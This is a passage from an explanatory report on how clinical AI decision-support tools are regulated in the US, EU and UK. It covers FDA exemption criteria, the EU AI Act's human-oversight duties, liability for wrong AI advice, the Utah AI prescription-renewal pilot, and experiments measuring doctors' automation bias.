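The FDA also broadened what counts as medical information. Arnall Golden Gregory's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator* explains that software can now use relevant information from accepted sources even if clinicians don't routinely discuss it. That may help developers who want to use newer blood tests, but it doesn't help those whose software analyses a genome or a pulse wave.

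### How the FDA classifies particular tools

The table applies the criteria to examples from the guidance. The exempt tools must also let the clinician review the basis for their advice. BNP is a hormone that rises when the heart is under strain.

| What the software does | Status | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Lists suitable cholesterol-lowering drugs from a patient's cholesterol and demographics | Exempt | It uses ordinary information from the record and offers options |
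| Suggests more frequent mammograms or an added ultrasound from family history, past mammograms and BRCA1 status in the record | Exempt | The BRCA1 result is already in the record |
| Lists follow-up options for a patient with chronic lung disease from age and average daily steps | Exempt | A daily average isn't a pattern |
| Predicts future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a BNP blood test | Enforcement discretion | It gives a single output |
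| Does the same with added genomic data of unestablished relevance | Device | Accepted sources don't support the added data |
| Does the same for the next 24 hours | Device | The decision is urgent |
| Recommends approved treatments from a file of genetic variants | Device | It analyses a pattern |
| Predicts admission for heart failure from daily wearable readings | Device | It gives a specific output for an urgent decision |
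| Checks continuous glucose readings every 30 minutes for low blood sugar | Device | It analyses a pattern for an urgent decision |
| Lists follow-up options after a mammogram without adequately disclosing its inputs | Device | The clinician can't review the basis |

The FDA doesn't explain the 24-hour example, though urgency is the obvious reason, and it doesn't specify where urgency ends. Software that predicts the risk of death 90 days after a lung transplant qualifies for enforcement discretion, which leaves the period between one day and three months unclear. The heart failure example has no time limit. Tools that predict Peter's risk over ten years are well beyond the unclear period.

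The mammogram example shows how much the FDA cares about disclosure. The developer trained the software on 100,000 cases from ten clinics, and the clinician has enough time to consider its advice. The software is still a device because the clinician can't tell which items in the record it considered, whether the developer tested it on independent data, or which variables most influenced the result.

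### What the exemption asks of the clinician

To qualify for exemption from device law, medical AI must let a clinician review the basis for its advice. A developer who can't meet this condition can instead ask the FDA to authorise the product as a device. The FDA authorised Viz HCM, which checks ECGs for signs of thickened heart muscle, in this way. A doctor may be unable to find the pattern that triggered a flag, but the FDA has reviewed evidence of how often the flags are right.

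The FDA doesn't review exempt software before sale, so clinicians have to rely more on their own judgement when using a simple calculator than when using an opaque neural network. A US calculator that misread codes in the record, as happened in the British QRISK2 fault, could have listed its inputs, cited its guideline and appeared to meet all four criteria while giving thousands of patients the wrong score. Buyers should therefore test exempt software on patients whose correct scores are known.

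The fourth criterion also concerns what the developer intends and discloses, which may differ from what clinicians do. Most of the information that the FDA recommends giving clinicians can go either in the software or in its labelling. Only details about the individual patient need to appear with the advice, so a developer could put the rest in a manual that Peter's doctor never opens. The FDA notes that some developers may need to test whether users can understand the information, but it doesn't ask for evidence that clinicians review it in ordinary work.

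The guidance also cites little evidence for its reasoning about over-reliance. It cites one paper, from a 2004 aeronautics conference, for the claim that automation bias gets worse in urgent situations. Studies of clinicians are better evidence of whether access to an explanation leads them to catch wrong advice.

### How a device reaches the market

The FDA places devices in three classes according to risk. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) puts the number of authorised AI devices at about 1,450, most of them in the moderate-risk Class II. There are three main routes to market:

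- In a 510(k) submission, the company shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market. Most AI devices took this route.
- A De Novo request is for a new type of device with low or moderate risk. If the FDA grants it, later products of the same type can use the 510(k) route.
- Premarket approval is for high-risk Class III devices and requires clinical evidence.

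In 2023, the FDA granted a De Novo request for Viz HCM, creating a new category for software that uses machine learning to suggest that a patient may have a cardiovascular condition and needs further tests. Apple's hypertension feature entered the same category through a 510(k) after a review of just under seven months, according to the FDA database. Although the category's definition refers to measurements made "as part of routine medical care", it now includes a watch feature that people use at home without a doctor.

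FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for Viz HCM* lists over-reliance as a risk of this software. To address it, the FDA requires companies to study whether users might misinterpret the output, and to state in the labelling that the output shouldn't replace a full clinical evaluation. In Viz's usability study, 16 participants worked through two scenarios. None made an error, and all showed they understood that they shouldn't use the flag to make a diagnosis. With so few participants, this result is compatible with a true error rate as high as about one in six. The study also doesn't show whether busy doctors will follow the instruction in practice.

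The evidence on accuracy came from 3,196 stored ECGs, so the study couldn't show whether the software changed doctors' decisions or helped patients. The software detected 75% of cases in men but only 61% in women, a gap unlikely to be due to chance. It detected 74% of cases at one hospital and 58% at another. FDA rules for the category require test data from at least three "geographically diverse" sites, but Viz used two hospitals in the Boston area and one in nearby Salem. A clinic elsewhere should check the software's accuracy on its own patients.

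Companies still use both routes. In July 2026, Caristo Diagnostics announced a De Novo authorisation for CaRi-Heart, which measures inflammation in the coronary arteries (Hodson, 2026, *FDA Grants De Novo Authorization for Coronary Inflammation Quantification Technology*). In August, Tempus AI received 510(k) clearance for software that checks ECGs for signs of high blood pressure in the lungs. The software is for people aged 40 or over who have symptoms, and clinicians should always interpret its result alongside other information (Hodson, 2026, *FDA Clears AI Product that Detects Pulmonary Hypertension from Standard ECGs*). A co-pilot that ran it on a healthy person like Peter would be using it outside the cleared population.

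The FDA can also exempt whole types of Class II device from the 510(k) requirement. In December 2025 it asked for comments on exempting several types of AI imaging software, including software for lesions suspicious of cancer (FDA (2025)). The Congressional Research Service says an exemption for several types of AI radiology device was under consideration. Exempt software would still be a device, but companies could sell it without first submitting evidence to the FDA.

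A buyer should ask the vendor to classify each function as exempt, under enforcement discretion or authorised. For an authorised function, the buyer can look up the intended patients and the test results in the FDA's public database. For the others, the vendor should be able to explain in writing why it thinks the function doesn't need authorisation.

### Wellness products

The FDA updated its guidance on wellness products on the same day as its guidance on decision support. The Cures Act separately excludes software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to diagnosing, preventing or treating a disease. A watch that counts Peter's steps to encourage him to walk more fits this exclusion. According to Mondaq's *FDA Relaxes Restrictions over Wearables and AI Decision Making Tools*, the new guidance also requires that a wellness product not provide ongoing alerts or monitoring to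 manage a disease.

A co-pilot might then use wellness data for a medical purpose. The FDA's lung disease example allows this for step counts, assuming the software explains how it collected the steps and warns the clinician about missing days or highly variable readings. But ArentFox Schiff's *FDA Issues Updated Guidance on Low-Risk General Wellness Devices* notes that the wellness guidance leaves open how much validation is enough. A step counter that is accurate in healthy adults may miss some slow steps in someone with lung disease. The co-pilot's developer should therefore test the readings in the patients the co-pilot will advise on, whether or not the wearable's maker has to.

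### How much the 2026 guidance changed

Lawyers disagree about the importance of the January guidance. McDermott Will & Schulte's *FDA loosens the reins* (2026) describes a more hands-off approach that lets companies sell more products without prior review. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) finds no "fundamental deregulatory shift", because many policies stayed the same. In preventive medicine, a company that sells a guideline calculator with one recommendation has gained a good deal, but one that analyses genomes or pulse waves has gained little, because the first criterion is in the statute and the FDA can't remove it.

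Other critics worry more about what happens after a product goes on sale. In 2024 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended that the FDA identify the new legal powers it needs to oversee AI devices, according to the Congressional Research Service. Congress has since required the FDA to report on whether it needs more authority to monitor how these devices perform in use. Others think the FDA's existing powers are adequate. Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, has proposed that Congress create a separate system for AI that academic medical centres build and use themselves, according to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*.

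JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* reports that the FDA also withdrew its guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software on 7 January. The decision-support guidance reissued three weeks later still refers developers to a document with that title, but now links to the version by an international forum of regulators. Developers can still use its methods, but the FDA no longer has its own guidance on the subject.

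### Changes later in 2026

In September 2026, the FDA website still listed the January guidance as final. That month the agency published a formal order, effective 11 September, for the category that began with Viz HCM (Blankenship, 2026, *FDA Sets New Rules for AI Software That Flags Possible Heart Conditions*). The classification had applied since August 2023, so the order changed little in practice.

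A potentially larger change concerns generative AI, which can produce free text and may give different answers to the same question. In June, the Congressional Research Service noted that the FDA did not appear to have authorised any device that uses generative AI. The FDA published a discussion paper on such devices on 18 August and invited comments until 19 October. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* states that the paper is not guidance and does not change policy.

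*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) proposes judging risk by what the software does and by the consequences of a wrong output. It lists four levels of activity: providing information without directing anyone, directing an action, acting under a professional's supervision, and acting autonomously. A cardiovascular risk score is at the lowest level, according to MedTech Dive. On this scale, software that shows Peter's 4% would only provide information, software that tells his doctor to start a statin would direct an action, and software that prepares the prescription and sends it once she approves would probably act under supervision. The January guidance has no such scale, although a prepared prescription is easier to approve without thought than a bare number.

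The proposal doesn't settle which generative tools are devices, as Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out. It also doesn't specify how much evidence each level of risk would require. It drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports doubts about the FDA's authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties.

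The FDA also asked whether it should accept more uncertainty before a generative product goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz notes that the agency has suggested this for other devices but has been reluctant to do it. For preventive software, monitoring would have to detect errors without waiting ten years to see which patients have heart attacks. Clinicians could check samples of the advice, which is one of the methods the FDA suggests. Until the FDA adopts a new policy, developers of generative co-pilots have to apply the same four criteria as developers of simple calculators, and will find it harder to show clinicians the basis for each answer.

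## Establishing who must decide and who is liable

Device law governs the software as a product, but it doesn't determine who may prescribe Peter's statin, how carefully the prescriber must review the software's advice, or who pays if the advice harms Peter. A doctor's authority over such decisions comes from four sources, each with its own enforcers.

| Source | What it requires | Who enforces it |
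|---|---|---|
| Licensing law | Only licensed people may practise medicine or prescribe certain drugs | Medical boards, professional regulators and prosecutors |
| Rules on AI | People must be able to oversee the system, or a professional must review its output | EU market surveillance authorities; US state attorneys general and licensing agencies |
| Professional codes | Doctors must be competent, inform patients and answer for their decisions | The regulator, if it issued the code; associations have little power over non-members |
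| Hospital policy | Staff may use only certain tools and must document certain decisions | The hospital, through employment contracts and the right to practise there |

Licensing law gives the doctor her strongest claim to the final decision, since software can't hold a licence. In the US, Peter needs a licensed prescriber to get a statin, whatever a co-pilot recommends. But many preventive measures need no prescriber. For example, he can measure his blood pressure at home if an app suggests it. Licensing law also has few rules on how a doctor must review advice. A doctor who approves 50 statins in five minutes meets the requirement for a licensed prescriber, although her regulator may consider it bad practice.

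A hospital can add to these duties but can't remove them. For instance, it can require doctors to give a written reason for every suggestion they reject, but it can't authorise software to prescribe.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

Most duties in the EU's AI Act of 2024 apply to "high-risk" systems. AI in a medical device is high-risk if device law requires an outside body to assess the device, according to Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*. The law firm concludes that this covers the vast majority of AI-enabled devices, including decision-support software. The exceptions are some low-risk devices that manufacturers can certify themselves. Manufacturers have to comply with both the AI Act and device law.

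*Article 14*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires the provider, usually the developer, to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for faults
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
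- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- stop the system safely

Article 14 of the EU AI Act is one of the few laws that mention automation bias by name, but it requires little. The provider has to enable a doctor to remain aware that she may over-rely on the software. A warning during training might be enough, and a doctor who knows about the bias can still be subject to it. Article 14 sets no limit on how often doctors may accept wrong advice. The hospital, rather than the provider, also controls some of the likely causes of over-reliance, such as four-minute appointments.

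Article 14 requires oversight of a medical co-pilot to be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and setting. It does not require a doctor to approve each suggestion, so a hospital might comply by having staff monitor the system and step in when something looks wrong. The article has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, where two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for policing and border control. The requirement that a doctor approve Peter's statin would still come from national licensing law.

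*Article 26*, on the European Commission's website, gives deployers, the organisations that use a system, their own duties. A hospital must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must monitor the system, suspend it if it appears to endanger patients, and report serious incidents. It must also keep the automatic logs under its control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Six months is far too short for a ten-year risk estimate, so a hospital that uses preventive software has a good argument for keeping logs much longer, within data protection law.

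These duties don't apply to medical devices yet. The high-risk rules were due to cover them from 2 August 2027, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed this by a year.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The Act's general provisions and most of its bans |
| 27 July 2026 | A weaker training duty: organisations must support their staff's AI literacy, where previously they had to ensure it |
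| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for the uses listed in Annex III, such as ranking emergency patients |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities, including older ones |

A co-pilot on the market before 2 August 2028 will be exempt from the high-risk rules until its design changes significantly, unless it is intended for public authorities. The regulation also allows the Commission to limit AI Act requirements where device law gives equivalent protection.

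Medical devices may leave this regime before it applies to them. In December 2025 the Commission proposed a reform of device law under which the AI Act would apply to medical devices only to a limited extent, according to Taylor Wessing. The European Parliament's health committee voted on the reform on 3 December 2026 and largely kept the Commission's text, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. On the same day TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing organisations, warned that fewer independent checks and exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients. Some of its members earn money from such checks. The exemption could remove the only explicit reference to automation bias in the law on medical AI, unless legislators add a similar one to device law.

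### Britain: separate regulators for doctors and software

Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act. The MHRA regulates software that counts as a medical device, and the General Medical Council (GMC) regulates the doctors who use it. The GMC's *Artificial intelligence and innovative technologies* makes doctors responsible for the decisions they take when using AI. The GMC also expects developers, employers and doctors who created, tested or updated a tool to remain responsible for that work once the tool is in use. But it can discipline only the people on its registers, so it can't enforce this expectation against a software company.

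The General Medical Council (GMC) received eight complaints involving AI in 2025 and six in the first half of 2026, according to Patient Safety Learning, a British charity. The GMC closed six of the 2025 complaints at the first stage and investigated the other two. The Nursing and Midwifery Council received four referrals in 2025. The low numbers could mean that AI rarely causes problems, or that patients rarely know when it is used in their care.

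The MHRA's rules may soon change. In September 2025 the MHRA set up an advisory body, the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, which received 761 responses to its call for evidence. According to the law firm Browne Jacobson's *AI in healthcare*, the main criticism was that the rules were designed for devices that don't change after sale. The *National AI Commission 2nd meeting public minutes* record that members considered unclear liability "a significant blocker" to adoption.

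The National Commission published its final report on 10 September 2026. Pathology in Practice's *Report sets out blueprint to accelerate safe AI adoption in UK healthcare* lists the Commission's recommendations, including monitoring devices throughout their life, publishing safety information and giving regulators tougher powers. The *Call for Evidence Summary of Findings*, published by the Commission, describes the Commission as "non-statutory", so its recommendations are not binding. The government and the MHRA have promised a formal response.

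### US state laws on treatment and on insurance

US states license doctors, and some have added rules on AI. Under Texas Senate Bill 1188, in force since September 2025, practitioners may use AI to recommend a diagnosis or treatment from a patient's record. They must stay within the scope of their licence, review the records the AI creates and tell patients that they use it. The attorney general can seek penalties of $5,000 to $250,000 per violation. The law would cover a Texas doctor who used a co-pilot to decide on Peter's statin. It would require her to review the AI's records, but she could do that without asking whether the recommendation makes sense.

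A stricter Illinois law, passed in 2025, covers only psychotherapy. A licensed professional must review and approve any treatment plan or therapeutic recommendation that AI produces, and the state can fine violators up to $10,000. California's Assembly Bill 3030, in force since January 2025, is milder. Clinics must add a disclaimer when they send patients clinical information written by generative AI, unless a licensed professional has read and reviewed it.

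California's Senate Bill 1120, the Physicians Make Decisions Act, governs health insurers, though it is often cited as a law that keeps doctors in charge of AI. When a health plan uses AI to decide whether care is medically necessary, only a doctor or another competent licensed professional may deny, delay or change that care. If an insurer's software rejected Peter's calcium scan, the law would require a qualified person to make that decision, but it would not apply if his own doctor approved an unnecessary scan without reading the AI's advice. Texas, Maryland, Arizona and Nebraska have also passed laws on insurers' use of AI.

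These insurance laws protect patients from refusals, but a preventive co-pilot can also harm people by recommending too much. If a vendor claims to comply with "physician review" laws, a buyer should check that the vendor means the laws that apply to treatment.

### What professional bodies expect of the doctor

The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the boards that license US doctors, adopted guidance on AI in April 2024. It holds doctors ultimately responsible for their use of AI. A doctor who follows an AI recommendation should be able to explain why, and simply implementing the advice may fall short of the standard of care even if the patient does well. A doctor who departs from the recommendation should document why. The guidance binds a doctor only if her state's board applies it.

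The American Medical Association's 2019 policy is that liability should fall on whoever is best placed to know an AI system's risks and prevent harm. If an organisation requires doctors to use a system and this prevents them from reducing the risk, the organisation should be liable. The association also wants developers of autonomous clinical AI to accept liability for the AI's failures and to carry insurance. These positions favour the association's members and do not bind courts.

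The World Medical Association, a federation of national medical associations, adopted a statement in October 2025 that calls for a "physician in the loop", an ethical standard with no enforcement mechanism of its own. The Medical Council of New Zealand's *Guidance on using artificial intelligence in patient care* carries more weight because the council is the regulator. It tells doctors to satisfy themselves that a tool is safe and suitable for the patient. For a polygenic score, doctors can do this only by relying on tests done by others.

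### Utah's trial of AI prescription renewals

Utah is testing an arrangement that may eventually not require a doctor to approve each decision. In January 2026 the state announced an agreement with Doctronic, a health technology company, that allows the company's AI system to renew prescriptions. The Utah Department of Commerce calls it the first state-approved programme in the US that lets AI legally take part in such decisions (*Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*, 2026). The legal basis is a "regulatory mitigation" agreement, under which Utah relaxes some of its rules for a company for one to three years.

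The AI in Utah's prescribing pilot can't start a new treatment. It can renew a drug for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed provider has already prescribed it, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) reports 192 eligible drugs, for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. Doctors review the AI's output for the first 250 patients, and the system passes certain cases to a human. Under these terms, Peter's doctor would still decide whether he should start a statin. But renewing it isn't purely clerical, because a renewal is also a chance to ask about side effects and check whether his cholesterol has fallen.

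The state published results from the first five months in May. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and that doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. Doctors therefore disagreed with six or seven recommended renewals for every 100 requests. Some of these disagreements may have been matters of opinion, but without a review all of those renewals would have gone ahead.

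The reviewers were the company's own doctors, and the sample was small. If the doctors saw the AI's recommendation before forming a view, automation bias could also have raised the rate of agreement. The state has started an independent review. These results come from a phase in which doctors were still checking the system's work, so they don't show how safe it is without that checking, although many descriptions call it autonomous.

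Even if none of the first 250 patients suffered serious harm, the true rate of such harm could still be as high as about 1.2%, or one patient in 83. The evidence that persuaded Doctronic's founders that the system was ready is indirect. According to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026), the company's 2025 study found that the AI reached the same diagnosis as clinicians in four out of five urgent telehealth cases, and a treatment plan in line with theirs in 99%. Diagnosing a new complaint is a different task from noticing that a long-term drug is no longer suitable.

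The trial has also exposed a dispute over who has authority over licensing law. Medical Economics' *Can AI safely renew your patients' prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the clinicians in charge of medical licensing in Utah say the programme blindsided them. ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot's renewal recommendations* reports that the Medical Licensing Board wrote to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy about it in April. In May that office examined whether to require access to the patient's existing health record. Its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) weighs the advantages of access against the information that US clinicians usually have when they renew a prescription. The comparison is fair for a busy clinic, but an AI without the record depends on the patient to mention a new drug that could interact with the one being renewed.

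### Who is exposed when advice is right or wrong

To win a malpractice claim, a patient generally has to show that the doctor owed a duty of care, fell below the standard of a reasonably competent doctor, and harmed the patient as a result. Software advice doesn't replace that standard. In the table, "right" advice means advice that a competent doctor would have accepted on the evidence available at the time, whatever happened to the patient later.

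| Advice | Doctor's response | Example | Who is exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Follows it | A patient at 12% risk takes a statin and develops severe muscle pain | Hardly anyone, unless the doctor failed to explain the risk |
| Right | Rejects it | A doctor dismisses a flag for thickened heart muscle, and the patient later collapses | Mainly the doctor, especially if she recorded no reason; possibly the hospital, if it had let false alarms swamp its staff |
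| Wrong | Follows it | The software misses a drug interaction, and the statin damages the patient's muscles | The doctor, if a careful doctor would have noticed; the manufacturer, if the product was defective; the hospital, if it set the software up badly |
| Wrong | Rejects it | A doctor refuses to prescribe a needlessly strong statin | Normally nobody, though the patient could sue over whatever she did instead |

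An article in Pulse for British GPs warns that a doctor who acts on inaccurate AI advice "may be held liable". Liability is not automatic, because negligence depends on whether it was reasonable for her to rely on the software. A doctor who prescribes despite an obvious drug interaction on the same screen is in a much weaker position than one whose calculator misread a code without showing an error.

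Causation is unusually hard to prove in preventive medicine. Suppose a fault shows Peter's risk as 1%, his doctor prescribes nothing, and he has a heart attack. If a statin prevents a quarter of such events, there is a 25% chance that it would have prevented his. Courts usually require more than 50%, so even the 45% reduction that the lipid guideline assumes for high-intensity statins would be too low. Some US states compensate patients for a lost chance of a better outcome, but Britain's highest court declined to do so in a 2005 case about a delayed cancer diagnosis.

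The problem gets worse as the number of patients grows. If a fault left 10,000 people with a 10% risk untreated, about 1,000 of them would have an event, and statins would have prevented 250 of those. The fault would clearly have harmed people, yet none of the 1,000 could show that they were probably among the 250. Lawsuits are therefore a poor safeguard against errors in long-term risk estimates. They work better for harms that appear quickly and have a clear cause, such as those from a drug interaction or an ignored warning about existing disease.

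### What mock jurors decided

Few published court decisions deal with clinical AI, so researchers have asked members of the public to judge invented cases. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) gave 2,000 US adults cases in which a doctor accepted or rejected AI advice and the patient was then harmed. When the AI had recommended standard care, participants judged doctors more favourably if they had accepted the advice. When it had recommended non-standard care, doctors who rejected the advice and gave standard care gained no similar protection. Doctors who fear lawsuits therefore have more reason to accept AI advice to give standard care than to reject AI advice to depart from it.

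Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes another experiment, published in NEJM AI the same year, in which more than 1,300 people read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed or a chest abnormality. For the brain bleed, 56% sided with the patient when the case didn't mention AI, 50% when the AI had missed the bleed too, and 73% when the AI had found it. For the chest case, the figures were 65%, 64% and 79%.

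AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports that participants were more lenient if they learned how often the AI was wrong. That could matter for an ECG tool such as Viz HCM, since most of its flags are false alarms. A juror who knows only that the software raised a warning may think the doctor ignored an obvious danger. If doctors expect this, they may order a scan after every flag to protect themselves, and would then rarely use their formal power to reject the advice.

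The order in which the doctor and the AI examine a case may also affect blame. Penn State's *How AI-integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a study of 282 people who read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged. Among those told that the radiologist had looked at the scan once, after the flag, 74.7% found that the radiologist had failed in the duty of care, compared with 52.9% of those told that the radiologist had looked both before and after seeing the AI's result. If the two groups were about the same size, the true difference is plausibly between 11 and 33 percentage points.

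The radiologist in both scenarios disagreed with the AI, although AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* says that jurors penalised doctors who "seemed to rubber-stamp" the AI's finding. Participants seem to have punished a disagreement that looked careless, and a first reading without the AI made it look more considered. The article also compares the 52.9% with 56.3% when no AI was used. The study had only two randomized groups, so the 56.3% probably comes from the 2025 experiment, which makes the comparison less reliable.

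Mock jurors decide alone after reading a short summary, while real jurors hear experts, receive instructions from a judge and argue with one another. A decision about a brain bleed is also easier to judge in hindsight than one about a statin. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to how often Peter's doctor would lose a case. The differences between randomized groups are better evidence, and they suggest a doctor who rejects AI advice should record her own assessment and her reasons.

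### The charge that doctors absorb the blame

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, much as a car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash. Peter's doctor could become one. She can't recalculate a polygenic score or see why a neural network flagged an ECG, yet her name is on the prescription. Nazem (2026), in *AI in the NHS must support doctors*, reports that British doctors fear being left responsible for errors in AI output. Nazem writes for MDDUS, an organisation that defends doctors against claims.

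One reply is that doctors have always relied on things they can't check. Peter's doctor doesn't verify how the laboratory measured his cholesterol, and if a plausible result turned out to be wrong, a court would be unlikely to blame her for trusting it. Negligence law requires reasonable care, so courts should treat an undetectable software error the same way. This is a good argument against making her pay damages, but she would still face the complaint, the investigation and the months of waiting.

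Others defend the doctor's responsibility because it gives someone close to the patient a reason to look for mistakes. That argument holds for errors the doctor can find, such as a missing drug or an implausible blood pressure. But the threat of blame can't make her better at finding a fault in the weights of a million genetic variants. It may only make her avoid the software, or follow it and keep records to protect herself.

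Manufacturers could bear more of the cost. A new EU directive on product liability, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, explicitly treats software as a product. A patient harmed by a defective product won't have to prove that the company was negligent. Courts can order the company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The company owes the patient just as much if someone else, such as a doctor, contributed to the harm. The directive covers physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm, so a patient who took an unnecessary pill for years without suffering either may have no claim.

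US patients have a harder time suing the manufacturer. Courts disagree about whether software is a product. Under the "learned intermediary" rule, a manufacturer of drugs or devices can usually meet its duty to warn patients by warning their doctor. Vendors of decision-support software that the FDA exempts can also argue that the doctor was supposed to catch the error, because exempt software must let the clinician review the basis for its advice.

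Hospitals and insurers can spread the cost in other ways. Since 2019, a state scheme has covered clinical negligence claims against GPs in England, so GPs don't pay damages for NHS work themselves. In Utah, Doctronic has malpractice insurance for its AI system. Insurance pays the patient but doesn't determine whose conduct the regulator will investigate.

The fairest way to divide liability is by what each party can check. The doctor should answer for whether the advice suits Peter, the hospital for how it installed the software and how much time it gave her, and the manufacturer for the calculation. No general rule guarantees this division, so a hospital should write it into the purchase contract. The contract should require the vendor to cover claims arising from errors in the model, keep each software version and its logs for at least as long as patients can sue, and hand them over if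 a doctor has to defend her decision.

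## Testing whether doctors follow wrong advice

A contract can divide the blame for wrong AI advice, but patients are better off if the doctor catches the error before acting on it. To test whether doctors do, researchers deliberately give them wrong advice.

### How the experiment works

Suppose researchers test doctors on Peter's case. Experts first agree on the right answer, which is to discuss a statin. One group of doctors sees the correct risk of 4%. Another group sees a risk of 8% and the advice to start a statin, because the software has recorded Peter as a smoker, although his notes show he has never smoked. A third group gets no advice. A computer assigns the doctors to groups at random, so a large difference between the groups' decisions almost certainly comes from the advice.

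The third group, which sees no advice, is needed because doctors also make mistakes unaided. If 45% of doctors who see the wrong advice start a statin straight away, and 20% of those who see no advice do the same, the wrong advice accounts for only 25 of the 45 percentage points.

In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 family doctors in Spain held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. A diagnostic assistant ran in every consultation, but the doctors could see its suggestions in only about half. When the assistant was wrong, doctors gave its diagnosis in 29 of 51 consultations (57%) if they could see it, and in 19 of 47 (40%) even if they could not. The 17-point difference could be due to chance. The difference was clearer in *AISIM*, a study of GPs and radiologists, where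 the odds of giving the AI's wrong answer were 3.8 times as high with the tool as without it.

These experiments can show how wrong advice affects doctors' decisions, but not how often this happens in a clinic, because the researchers choose how often the advice is wrong. They have made it wrong in between a quarter and half of the cases. If wrong advice misleads an extra 25 doctors in every 100, software that is wrong half the time would cause 125 bad decisions per 1,000 patients, while software that is wrong 2% of the time would cause five.

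The error rate may also affect how doctors behave. Doctors who see three errors in an hour may become suspicious, while those who have approved 200 sensible suggestions may stop checking. In an experiment, knowing that a careless answer won't harm a patient could make doctors less careful than usual, but knowing that someone will score their answers could make them more careful. They also can't ask the patient questions, such as whether he smokes.

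Most of these experiments test errors of commission, in which doctors act on wrong advice. Errors of omission matter just as much in prevention but need a different test, in which the software leaves out a warning and researchers count how many doctors notice.

### What researchers had found by 2023

In the best-known experiment, described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with help from a system the radiologists believed was a new AI product. For each mammogram, the supposed AI suggested a BI-RADS category, the standard rating of how suspicious a mammogram looks. To establish trust, the first ten suggestions were all correct. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

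| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings with right advice | Correct ratings with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists misread most of the cases in which the advice was wrong. According to the review, these percentages should not be applied to practice, because the study did not test a real product and 30% of the suggestions in the main set were wrong. The run of ten correct suggestions at the start is fairly realistic, though, because a co-pilot that is usually right would gain doctors' trust in the same way.

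Later that year, Jabbour and colleagues published a study in JAMA of systematically biased AI, which repeatedly made the same kind of mistake. Clinicians read descriptions of hospital patients with acute respiratory failure and judged the likely cause. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, they were right 73% of the time without AI, 75.9% with a standard model and 61.7% with a biased one. Two-thirds of them hadn't known that AI could be biased by patients' demographics. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) found that inaccurate predictions also made clinicians' treatment decisions for the same illness less accurate than they were without AI.

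The Jabbour study included a baseline without AI, so it shows that wrong advice can be worse than none. *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, which tested advice on choosing antidepressants, shows the same. Clinicians' accuracy was 35.7% with no recommendation, 38.4% with a correct one and 29.9% with an incorrect one. The gain from correct advice could be due to chance. If it is real, the software would have to be right about 68% of the time to do more good than harm.

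### Forty-four trained doctors and a chatbot

An obvious response to these results is to train doctors to question AI. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues) tested doctors who already had such training. The researchers recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course on large language models, the systems that generate text for chatbots such as ChatGPT. The course covered what the models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically.

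Each of the 44 doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, for a total of 264. They could choose to consult recommendations from GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, alongside ordinary reference sources. The recommendations for 22 doctors had no errors, while the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations for each of the other 22. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT.

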